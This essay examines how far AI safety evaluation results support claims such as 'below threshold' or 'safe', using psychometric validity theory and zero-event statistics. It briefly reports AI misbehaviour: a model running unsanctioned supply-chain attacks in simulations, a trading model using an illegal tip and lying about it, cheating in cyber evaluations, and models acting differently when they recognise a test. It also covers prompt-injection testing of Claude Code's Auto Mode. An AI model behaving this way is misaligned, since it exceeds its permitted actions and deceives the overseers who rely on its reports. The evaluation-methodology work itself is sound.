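# What an AI safety evaluation result permits readers to conclude

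## How an evaluation result becomes a safety claim

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause harm, whether it tends to misbehave, or how well its protections hold up against people who want to misuse it. Some evaluations consist of a few hundred questions marked by a second model, while others take specialists several weeks. AI companies, government institutes and outside firms run these evaluations, often before a model is released. Ministers, journalists and the companies then cite the results when they argue about whether a model is safe enough to use.

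An evaluation result shows only whether a specified model did specified tasks under specified conditions. Claims based on it are usually broader and need evidence that the test alone does not supply.

Suppose a company gives its new model 40 written biology tasks, with one attempt each, a standard prompt and no internet access. The model fails all 40. Testers call this a null result, meaning the ability they looked for did not appear. The company then publishes a system card, a document that reports a model's evaluations and the developer's conclusions from them. In it, the company writes that the model is "below the threshold" for biological risk. A newspaper then runs the headline "New AI model is safe, tests find".

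"The model failed 40 biology tasks," "the model is below the threshold" and the headline "the model is safe" are three different claims. The first records what happened, and anyone with the logs can check it. The second is about what the model could do in biology generally, measured against a line the company drew. It could be false even if all 40 failures were real, because a better prompt, a search tool or a tenth attempt might have produced a pass, or the tasks might have missed the part of the work where a model helps most. The third is broader still, because "safe" also covers hacking, fraud and the model's conduct when nobody is checking, which biology tasks don't test.

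In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, an article published with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Batalis (2026) applies two questions from graduate-school journal clubs to AI evaluations: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? Batalis, a biochemist, gives the example of a paper reporting that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein. The evidence is a Western blot, a test of how much of a given protein a sample contains, which shows less of the protein in treated cells. But the cells might be making as much as before and breaking it down faster. The blot measures only the amount of protein, so it can't establish why the amount fell. Batalis does not mean this as a criticism of evaluations. A well-designed test can give a sound result that doesn't fully support the broader claim, and researchers can use that gap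 to decide which test to run next.

### What evaluators test, and where they report it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs many of these evaluations. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how AISI tested whether any of three OpenAI models could, by itself, find and exploit a route into a practice company network called Zero Energy. The network's design had passed a security review, and its builders had not deliberately planted a way in.

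A propensity evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, rather than what it is able to do. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), for example, testers asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity exercise, then watched whether it would go out of bounds and attack the supply chain by corrupting software that other people depend on. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing real was harmed. AISI also switched off the classifiers that would normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

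Safeguard evaluations test how well refusals, filters and monitoring prevent misuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's protections as the other's. AISI had also found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

None of these evaluations can replace another. A very dangerous model can have strong safeguards, and a low rate of misbehaviour is not evidence of low ability. Evaluations of the same kind can also use different methods. An undated explainer from CSET distinguishes tests of a model's outputs from tests of what people can do with the model, such as uplift studies, which compare how participants perform a task with and without AI help. A test of outputs can show that a model produces a piece of information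 without showing that the information is useful to an attacker.

The companies test their own models first. AISI, its counterparts in other countries, and non-profits and firms such as METR, Apollo Research and Faculty AI also test them, but these outsiders mostly depend on being invited. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. It reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

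Readers meet the results in system cards, in evaluators' own reports and blog posts, and then in the press. Some results are never published. Ilott and Leung, AISI's director and chief technology officer, explained in *Our First Year* in November 2024 that the institute could not publish everything because results often contain sensitive material. So a reader may see a claim without being able to see the result behind it.

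### Three forms of claim

An existence claim is a claim that a model can do something, or has done it, at least once. AISI made one when it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy. One genuine success establishes such a claim, however often the model fails elsewhere.

A prevalence claim states how often a model does something in a particular setting. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, makes such a claim using the figure from the propensity test above. The headline is careful because it specifies "UK AISI simulations". Without those words, a reader would think the model attacks software projects in nearly a third of its ordinary work, which the test did not examine.

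Threshold claims assert that a capability, rate or risk lies below or above a stated level. They matter most to policy because companies have tied their own commitments to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies. The policies METR studied set thresholds for abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says recent models have crossed new thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger security and deployment protections. A claim that a model is below a threshold is harder to support than an existence claim because it asserts that something is absent.

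### The steps between a test and a decision

Six steps separate what a tester sees from what a decision-maker does about it.

1. From runs to a rate. The same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, even with its randomness setting at zero. In its trends report AISI ran each task ten times per model unless it noted otherwise. In expert red teaming, where specialists probe a model by hand, it usually tries each scenario once.

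2. From a score to a property. Skill at biology is a construct: nobody can observe it directly, so testers infer it from indicators such as exam answers. Batalis asks readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, and then to pick it out of four cities, three of them European capitals. Both exercises reveal something about a person's geography, but they are different evidence. In the same way, a model that spots errors which testers have planted in a laboratory protocol has not thereby shown that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment.

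3. From failure to inability. Much depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts to bring out a model's best performance. In AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, the institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the ceiling that a well-motivated attacker might reach. Fourteen months later it still acknowledged that it may generally underestimate that ceiling.

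4. From test to use. AISI tested Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, whereas members of the public meet those safeguards. A model may also show evaluation awareness, recognising that it is in a test, and behave differently for that reason. It need not mention the recognition in its output.

5. From a demonstration to a likelihood. For the world's first AI safety summit, in 2023, Apollo Research built a fictional company with a language model as its stock trader, put the model under pressure to perform and passed it an illegal tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it afterwards. In AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute reported the number and added that the work was a demo of a single example, with no conclusion about how likely such behaviour would be in real deployment.

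6. From a result to a decision. A score becomes an estimate of risk only with a risk model, an account of how the measured ability would lead to actual harm, by whose hand and past what obstacles. AISI wrote in October 2024 that without rigorous risk modelling it could not translate results into assessments of risk at all. It also wanted to define in advance which results would count as above a threshold. Somebody then has to weigh the risk against other things, and that choice does not follow from any test.

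Different claims depend on different steps. The existence claim about Zero Energy requires a success that the model did not get by cheating, but it does not require a rate or an estimate of likelihood. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The company in the invented example must show that the model's failures reflect inability before it can make a claim about a threshold, and 40 single attempts with one prompt provide very little evidence of that. Calling a model "safe" requires all of the steps for every serious kind of harm.

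### Why AISI does not certify models

The newspaper in the example treated a test as a certificate. AISI had evaluated 16 models by November 2024 and more than 30 systems by the end of 2025, and it has said explicitly that it does not issue certificates. When it first described its approach, in February 2024, it called evaluation a nascent science with virtually no established standards. Its tests were therefore not comprehensive assessments of safety, and it stated that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It also disclaimed responsibility for developers' release decisions.

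In October 2024 AISI thought the science was "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function", meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. It still thought independent tests were valuable because they check what companies say about their own models and give governments early notice of new risks. The following month Ilott and Leung wrote that the tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that AISI never endorses the safety of a particular model. The October statement is a judgement about the maturity of the science and could change as the science improves, but Ilott and Leung were describing a policy, which might well stay in place even then.

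Those statements are now two years old, and newer ones address the question indirectly. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, that rapid progress in capabilities had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. It said its role was to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it was not seeking to mandate requirements. Stan (2026) reports in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* that Narayan, the UK's AI minister, called testing "good but clearly insufficient", though he was arguing for stronger national defences, not about what a test can prove.

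In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten critical gaps in the UK's arrangements. It also notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when public and company assessments differ. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the national accreditation service certify firms that test AI to a high enough standard. Certification would confirm that a firm is competent to run tests, but the firm could still overstate what its results mean.

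### Publishing the inferences with the result

In its simplest form, the proposal is that whoever publishes an evaluation result should state beside it which inferences it supports and which it does not. Auditors should also review published results and compare the claims people have made from them with the evidence. A permitted inference here means a claim that a result supports, given the evidence for every step from the result to the claim.

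In the invented example, the company would write that its model solved none of 40 tasks with one prompt and one attempt at each. It would add that the result doesn't show what the model could do with a search tool or more attempts, and that it isn't evidence about hacking. If the company still wanted to say "below the threshold", it would have to explain why it thinks a model above the threshold would have solved some of these tasks. If the newspaper ignored all this, its readers would be able to see the omission.

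No single standard requires this, though parts of it already exist. In its abstract for the Zero Energy test, AISI warns that the results do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged, as in public deployment. This warning is more useful than a general notice that all evaluations have limitations, because it identifies a specific mistake readers are likely to make. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, reports that the ten members of an international network of government evaluators agreed that evaluators should explicitly lay out their justifications and uncertainties when results support claims about real-world impact. The members did not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be.

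Publishing a full account of a bioweapons test might help people who want to build such weapons. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's AI safety institute has argued for selective disclosure, in which evaluators state what a test was for and how they ran it, but withhold the hazardous questions and the methods for defeating safeguards. Within that limit, evaluators can still state which inferences a result supports. For example, they can say that a test covered planning an experiment but not carrying it out, without revealing any questions.

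*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (NAAIMES, July 2026), the network's first guidance for outside evaluators, advises them to define precisely, and in advance, what they intend to measure, partly because the definition "bounds the scope of the claims" they can make. But it excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and still have no guidance on what to conclude. Psychologists met the same difficulty with examinations and personality tests long before language models existed. One of them, Michael Kane, called the written chain of inferences from a score to its use the interpretation/use argument.

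## How psychological testing decides what a score may mean

For the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists treated validity as a quality of the test itself. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes Kelley, who wrote in 1927 that the problem was "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure". To find out, testers compared scores with a criterion, meaning an outcome or judgement they already trusted. Guilford expressed an extreme form of this approach in 1946, writing that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates".

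That rule is too permissive. Among schoolchildren, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but measuring height is not a way to test vocabulary. The rule also requires a trustworthy criterion, and often there isn't one.

American states, for example, let people practise medicine only with a licence, and candidates must pass an exam to get one. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, give the purpose as ensuring that practitioners have at least a minimum level of competence, to protect the public. An exam board that wanted to validate its exam in the old way could compare scores with supervisors' ratings, but a supervisor may see only a few cases, or may reward confidence. It could look at how patients fare, but that depends on how ill they were to begin with. If the scores and the ratings disagree, the board can't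 tell which is wrong.

### Cronbach and Meehl on constructs

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses tests that have no adequate criterion, meaning no independent measure good enough to check the scores against. Cronbach and Meehl had both served on an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what testers should investigate before publishing a test. Their paper describes a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Someone who instead watches whether the patient counts the dots in a test figure may have just as good, or just as poor, a sample of rigid behaviour, so the psychiatrist's rating isn't more accurate just because it is called the criterion.

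Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweaty palms, that number and a description of the study are enough. But if the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, readers can reasonably ask for more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl then add more imaginary results, in which X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of who is tense and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X also has almost no relation to social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

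The evidence works because people already have some theory of anxiety, which predicts who should score high. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network, a set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and, in some cases, to things people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from this network, so if two researchers mean different things by "aggressiveness", the same evidence may convince one that a test measures it and the other that it doesn't.

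For the licensing exam, a theory of clinical competence would predict that final-year students outscore first-years and that a weekend course in exam technique makes little difference to scores. According to Cronbach and Meehl, a test whose scores rise with coaching may still be a good measure of thinking if the coaching also improves pupils' thinking at school, but it is a poor measure if only the scores rise.

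When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or how the study was run, and the result alone doesn't show which. Cronbach and Meehl allowed researchers to adopt any of these explanations without proof, provided they collected new data afterwards. They were stricter with people who use tests to make decisions, who aren't justified in basing a final decision on a test until there is evidence to support it.

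Cronbach and Meehl didn't expect to express how well a test measures its construct as a single number, but they thought it was sometimes possible to set upper and lower bounds. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. So if a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, at least 16% of what the test reliably measures is something other than creativity, and creativity's share is at most 84%. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on that share.

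Seventy years ago, Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". A test can support several inferences, and some can be sound while others aren't. An author should therefore state the proposed interpretation, the evidence and reasoning behind it, and how well the evidence supports it. Cronbach and Meehl also held authors ethically responsible for preventing "unsubstantiated interpretations from appearing as truths", and they counted a claim as unsubstantiated unless its evidence was public. Their position is close to the proposal that evaluators should publish the permitted inferences with each result.

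### Messick's single concept and two threats

Cronbach and Meehl presented construct validity as one of four kinds of validity, so testers could choose whichever kind was easiest to show. An exam board might have experts confirm that its questions matched the syllabus, call this content validity, and gather no other evidence of validity.

Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, objected to treating the kinds of validity as substitutes for one another. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) defines validity as one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions people base on scores. The evidence includes the test's match with the syllabus, the thought processes behind the answers, the relations between parts of the test, the results in other groups and settings, the relations with outside measures, and the consequences of using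 the scores.

According to Messick, two things can go wrong with any score. Construct underrepresentation means the test covers too little of the construct. A written medical exam doesn't test whether a candidate can examine a patient, so a high score can't support a claim about the whole job of being a doctor. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the construct affects the scores. It can lower them, as when a candidate knows the medicine but reads English slowly, or raise them, as when a candidate has seen the questions before or can guess the right option from its wording.

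Messick thought both threats were present in all assessments. Fixing one doesn't fix the other and may make it worse. For example, a board that worries about narrow coverage might replace some written questions with a simulated consultation, in which an actor plays the patient. But Messick warns that realistic simulations also contain contextual clues. A candidate who knows that exam patients always have something wrong with them can look for an illness with more confidence than most family doctors can.

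Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test also depends on the claim. Skill in explaining mathematics distorts the scores if the test is meant to measure mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a broader construct that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Messick admits that this is "a tricky and contentious issue". A board likewise has to decide whether writing clear notes is part of clinical competence, and it should decide before it sees who fails.

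All of this applies to more than people. Messick used "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour, and included attributes of groups, institutions and objects. His definition can also cover language models, and researchers have since written validity frameworks specifically for them.

### Kane's four inferences

Messick held that almost any information about a test can bear on what its scores mean. This unified concept of validity is awkward to use because a board needs some way to decide what to collect first. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature gave much more guidance on how to collect each kind of evidence than on which kinds to collect in a specific case.

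Kane's remedy was to begin with the claim. The tester first writes the interpretation/use argument, stating what each inference assumes, and then checks those assumptions. Brennan (2013), commenting on Kane's later work, reduces the method to specifying the claims and then evaluating how plausible they are. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the framework, identifies four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications (which other writers call decision).

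*Establishing the Validity of Licensing Examination Scores* (Boulet, 2019) applies the framework to the Level 2 Cognitive Examination, a computer-based test of clinical knowledge. The test is part of COMLEX-USA, a series of exams for osteopathic physicians, one of the two kinds of fully licensed doctor in the United States. The board wants to use a candidate's answers to decide whether that person should be allowed to treat patients.

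Scoring is the inference from a candidate's answers to a score, and it assumes that the score properly captures what the candidate did. On a computer-based exam, this requires a correct answer key, clear questions and the same conditions for everyone. The board can check the questions and answer options by trying them out before they count. When examiners judge a performance by watching it, *Validation of educational assessments* also looks for evidence about how the board selected and trained them. Boulet accepts the standardised conditions of the Level 2 exam as support for the scoring inference.

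Generalisation means using the score on these questions to estimate how the candidate would do on all the questions the board might have set. It assumes that the sample of questions is representative and large enough. The evidence for this includes the exam's blueprint, which sets how many questions come from each area, and statistics on how consistent results are across different questions or examiners.

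A longer exam leaves less to luck. If the pass mark is 65%, a candidate who could answer 70% of all the possible questions would fail a randomly drawn 40-question exam about 19% of the time, and a 400-question exam a little over 1% of the time. But if the blueprint leaves out emergency medicine, a longer exam only measures everything else more precisely.

Extrapolation is the inference from exam performance to performance in practice, and for licensing exams it is usually the hardest inference to support. Hudson and colleagues, in the study Boulet was commenting on, compared Level 2 scores with scores on COMAT, another set of exams for osteopathic students. COMAT scores explained roughly 24% to 46% of the variation in Level 2 scores, and the clinical subject scores explained 68%.

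Those are strong relationships, yet Boulet calls the evidence arguably "weak". People who do well on one test tend to do well on others. These two exams also share a format, a development process and some content, and students take them at around the same time. The study could therefore do little to establish the exam's claim, although unrelated scores would have been a major threat to at least one of the exams.

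Evidence from real medical practice would be more persuasive, but Boulet explains why it is difficult to get. People who fail the exam don't practise, so researchers can't compare their patients with those of people who passed. Data on patients and disciplinary actions are hard to obtain. Doctors also work in teams, and their results depend on the hospital and how sick the patients are. AI companies face a version of the first problem. If a company withholds a model because it did alarmingly well on a test of dangerous abilities, nobody finds out what the public would have done with it.

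The last inference, decision, goes from the interpreted score to an action. It rests on the assumptions that the pass mark is set sensibly and that acting on it does more good than harm. The board can err by letting an unqualified doctor practise (a false positive) or by keeping out a qualified one (a false negative). For a given exam, raising the pass mark reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so the board must decide how bad each error is. It can support its choice with a documented procedure for setting the mark and estimates of both error rates.

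Retakes complicate those estimates, and Margolis and colleagues treat them as a special issue. The error rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to the error rate of a system that allows several. If an unqualified candidate has a 10% chance of passing by luck each time, and learns nothing in between, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

A decision based on a test score can also lack support when the score is sound. Margolis and colleagues describe a case in Utah, where the licensing board for barbers and cosmetologists ordered someone to stop braiding hair without a licence. The court held that African hair braiding fell outside the board's interest in protecting the public, so even a good cosmetology exam would not have justified the order. Kane made the general point in 2013 that validating an interpretation does not validate a use that rests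 on it, and that rejecting a use does not necessarily discredit the interpretation.

The practical guide recommends gathering evidence for all four inferences but concentrating on the most questionable assumptions. That advice is inconvenient to follow. Boards have plenty of data on scoring and consistency because every sitting produces more, but for the Level 2 exam, the doubtful part is the link to patients.

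Kane's four inferences only roughly match the six steps from an AI test to a decision. Generalisation is close to the step from runs to a rate, and extrapolation covers much of the reasoning from a score to real use. The main step added for AI is concluding that a model can't do a task from the fact that it failed. Testers of a language model have to show that they got a serious attempt, whereas a licensing board can usually assume one, because candidates have studied for the exam and badly want to pass.

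### What the 2014 Standards ask of developers and users

The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education have published joint standards for testing since 1966. The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines validity as how far evidence and theory justify interpreting scores in a particular way for a particular use. No test is therefore valid in general, and the commentary calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect.

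Under Standard 1.1, the developer should set out how people should interpret and use the scores, which population the test is for, and what construct it is meant to assess. Standard 1.2 calls for a rationale for each interpretation, with a summary of the evidence and theory. The commentary adds that the summary should give due weight to findings that go against the interpretation.

Standard 1.3 covers interpretations that the developer hasn't proposed. If people are likely to interpret a score in a way that nobody has evaluated or that the evidence contradicts, the developer should make this clear, and "potential users should be strongly cautioned about making unsupported interpretations". The commentary calls for a specific warning against any particular misuse that experience suggests is likely.

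Under Standard 1.4, anyone who interprets a score for a use that nobody has validated must defend that interpretation, by giving a rationale and, if necessary, gathering more evidence. Suppose a hospital ranks applicants for training posts by their licensing scores. The exam board may have shown that people above the pass mark are competent enough to practise, but that doesn't show that someone 40 points above the mark will be a better surgeon than someone 20 points above it. The hospital has to show that itself.

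The Standards illustrate this division of labour with a school district that tests children before kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. The developer must show that the test measures readiness for school. The district must defend the policy, which could be bad even if the test is accurate, because the children with low scores might benefit most from attending.

In the invented case of the 40 biology tasks, the company should have expected the headline "New AI model is safe, tests find", so under Standard 1.3 it should have warned against that specific reading. Under Standard 1.4, the newspaper would be responsible for justifying the word "safe". The analogy is weaker for the newspaper, since the Standards are written for people who use tests professionally and most journalists have never heard of them. It fits AI companies better, because a company that runs its own evaluation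 and then cites it in a decision to release the model is both the test's developer and its user, and has both sets of duties.

The Standards also say that strong evidence for one part of an interpretation "in no way diminishes" the need for evidence on the other parts. Excellent statistics on consistency can't make up for a board's lack of data on patients.

### Whether validity is a fact about the test

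Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected much of this in 2004. They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, validity is a property of the test. A working thermometer responds to temperature whether or not anyone has argued that it does, and a persuasive argument can't fix a broken one. Borsboom later complained that under Kane's approach, any kind of evidence could support any kind of interpretation, which left the approach's connection to measurement unclear.

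Under the causal account, a tape measure doesn't measure vocabulary, because a child's vocabulary has no effect on the child's height, however strongly the two are correlated. The account also gives researchers the right experiment, which is to change the attribute and see whether the score changes with it. A board that followed this advice would look closely at how candidates arrive at their answers and pay less attention to correlations with other exams.

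Even so, people have to infer from studies whether an attribute causes test scores, and someone has to set out that inference so that others can criticise it. A defender of Kane can fairly reply that this is what a validity argument is for. The causal account is also incomplete, because even if clinical knowledge does cause high scores, the board still needs evidence about work with patients, a defensible pass mark and a view on errors. And "clinical competence" may be a convenient name for many separate skills, in which case no single attribute causes the scores, though an exam that samples those skills well might still be worth having.

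Borsboom could accept all of that and reply that these questions are about whether to use a test, not whether it measures anything. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which question the word "validity" should refer to. Someone reading an evaluation result can use the two accounts together fairly well. The causal question is a demanding check on the step from a score to a property, and Kane's method covers the steps before and after it. The theoretical argument continues. The second edition of *Frontiers of Test Validity Theory* (2025) still treats measurement, causation and meaning as fundamental problems, and *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* acknowledges that no definition of validity satisfies every side.

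### Whether consequences belong in validity

Messick's most disputed proposal was to count the social consequences of testing as part of validity. Messick reasoned that the values behind a test's use partly determine what its scores mean, so a harmful side effect may show that the scores don't mean what people thought. But Messick didn't claim that every bad outcome makes a test invalid. Suppose a medical licensing exam fails an unusually large share of candidates who grew up speaking another language. If they knew the medicine but ran out of time reading, and doctors don't need to read that fast, the scores are misleading. If they went to worse medical schools and learned less, the scores may be accurate and the problem is social policy.

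The 2014 Standards make almost the same distinction. Evidence about a test's consequences bears on validity when someone can trace those consequences to a flaw in the test, such as missing content or an irrelevant influence on scores. Otherwise, the consequences may still be a good reason to stop using the test, but they don't invalidate the interpretation of its scores.

Gregory Cizek, an education professor at the University of North Carolina, argues that the field has used "validity" for both how well evidence supports the meaning of a score and how well it supports a particular use, which Cizek considers incompatible concerns. Cizek would limit validation to the score's meaning and justify its use separately. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the combined definition, treating interpretation and use as one idea rather than a sequence of steps, because people design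 a test with some use in mind and research should examine whether it is adequate for that purpose. The disagreement remains unresolved. When Cizek took part in a public discussion with the two researchers who wrote the validity chapter for the newest edition of the field's main handbook, one of them acknowledged in the Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022) that they had long disagreed, particularly over consequences.

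Everyone in this dispute thinks somebody should examine the consequences before acting on a score, but who has to do it depends on how validity is defined. If consequences are part of validity, a developer must study them before calling the work finished, whereas if they are a separate matter, the developer can hand over an accurate score and leave the rest to the user, who may lack the money or the data. Still, Cizek's separation has an advantage for AI evaluations because it makes it harder for a company to present a decision about acceptable risk as a measurement.

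### What test makers do in practice

Test makers have often fallen short of these rules. Cronbach and Meehl complained in 1955 that, for many tests of constructs, test makers had done no validation or had offered "a finespun network of rationalizations" instead. The professional recommendations of the day included outlining the underlying theory in the manuals of such tests and organising the evidence around it. They listed this as "very desirable" rather than "essential" because it went beyond what test authors were doing.

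Sixty years later, the definitions had improved more than the practice. *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* cites several writers, from 2012 to 2014, who worried that the emphasis on interpretation and use had not got much beyond theoretical discussion. Boulet describes the validity evidence as "far from complete" even for the Level 2 medical exam, which has a careful design process and a large body of research behind it. Standards 1.1 to 1.4 assign duties to developers and users, but they don't assign anyone to check that those duties are carried out.

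*Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* raises another problem. Most of the debate has concerned the interpretations that developers intend, but the people who receive scores can have difficulty reading them that way. A developer could therefore comply with Standard 1.3, print a clear warning, and still have readers draw the conclusion it warned against. Finding out whether they do requires giving the report to some of those readers and asking them what they think it means.

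## From observed runs to a rate

Evaluators have to turn individual runs into a rate before anyone can argue about what the score means. Readers can check this calculation if the publisher gives the counts, but publishers often don't. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models. Only one result included the exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful behaviour, and none included enough information to tell how far the trials depended on one another.

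### What a count of zero rules out

Suppose testers run n trials and never see the event they are looking for. The observed rate is 0%, but a model that misbehaves once in a thousand runs would also produce that result in most short tests. The testers can still work out how high the true rate could plausibly be.

Assume that each trial has the same probability p of producing the event, and that the outcome of one trial doesn't affect the others. The chance that a single trial passes without the event is 1 − p, so the chance that all n do is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows. The upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches exactly 5%:

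(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than the bound, the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one event. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3 divided by n. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in 1983.

| Trials, with no events | Exact upper bound | 3 divided by n |
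|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 72 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 720 | 0.415% | 0.417% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

The hypothetical company whose model failed 40 biology tasks could therefore say that the model probably solves fewer than about 7% of such tasks when given that prompt and one attempt at each. This estimate assumes that the 40 tasks are a random sample of some larger set.

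The 95% describes the method, which gives a bound above the true rate at least 95 times in 100. It doesn't mean this model's rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that would also depend on how likely different rates were before the test. Other methods give somewhat different bounds. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that manage computer networks, reports no unsafe actions in 240 attacks and uses a two-sided Wilson interval to get an upper bound of 1.58%. The formula above gives a slightly less cautious 1.24%. The paper sensibly limits its result by calling it a "sample-level safety estimate".

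Zero events are weak evidence about rare behaviour. Kaur considers a model that gives no harmful output on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, and compares two possible harm rates. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, someone who began by thinking them equally likely should now give the higher one only about a 7% chance. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. So a company can learn a lot about common failures from a few hundred trials, but getting the upper bound below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no harmful output.

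### The zero in the Auto Mode test

Claude Code is an Anthropic product in which a Claude model writes and runs code on a user's computer. In August 2026 Anthropic made Auto Mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an automated classifier checks the model's actions, which users previously had to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change partly with a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the AI will read.

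An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Auto Mode. The scenarios can work, since they succeeded 19.03% of the time against an OpenAI model in its Full Access mode.

If all 720 runs are independent, the upper bound is about 0.4%, or one in 240. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, it is about 4%, or one in 25.

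Running a scenario again shows whether chance variation in the model's output changes the result, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a new scenario. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 coding problems, five times under each of two prompts. About 80% of the problems came out the same way in all five runs. Pooling all the runs as though they were independent gave a margin of error about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the same 99 problems.

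The 0.4% Auto Mode bound therefore applies to the average success rate over these 72 scenarios if someone reran them on the same setup, while the 4% bound applies to new scenarios from the same source. The 4% bound holds however similar the ten repeats of each scenario are, because an attack can't be more likely to fail ten times in a row than to fail once.

Statisticians handle cases in between with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike those runs are, normally from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives an effective number of trials. With ten runs per scenario and ρ at 0.5, the 720 runs count as about 131 independent trials, and the bound is roughly 2.3%. Kaur warns that using an effective number in the exact formula gives only an approximation.

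But nobody can estimate ρ from 720 zeros, because every scenario gave the same result. Software can hide this problem. A common method for calculating a margin of error resamples the scenarios at random many times and measures how much the rate changes. With all 72 scenarios at zero, the rate never changes, so the method returns an interval from 0% to 0%. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that such an interval is not evidence of zero uncertainty.

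Even 72 may be too high a count if several scenarios rely on the same trick. If the scenarios came from only 12 designs, and all the attacks of one design succeeded or failed together, the bound would be 22%. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break EU law, runs 600 requests ten times each. Because those requests all derive from 60 originals, it calculates its margins of error by treating the requests from each original as one cluster. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses the term "pseudoreplication" for the mistake of counting repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of separate things.

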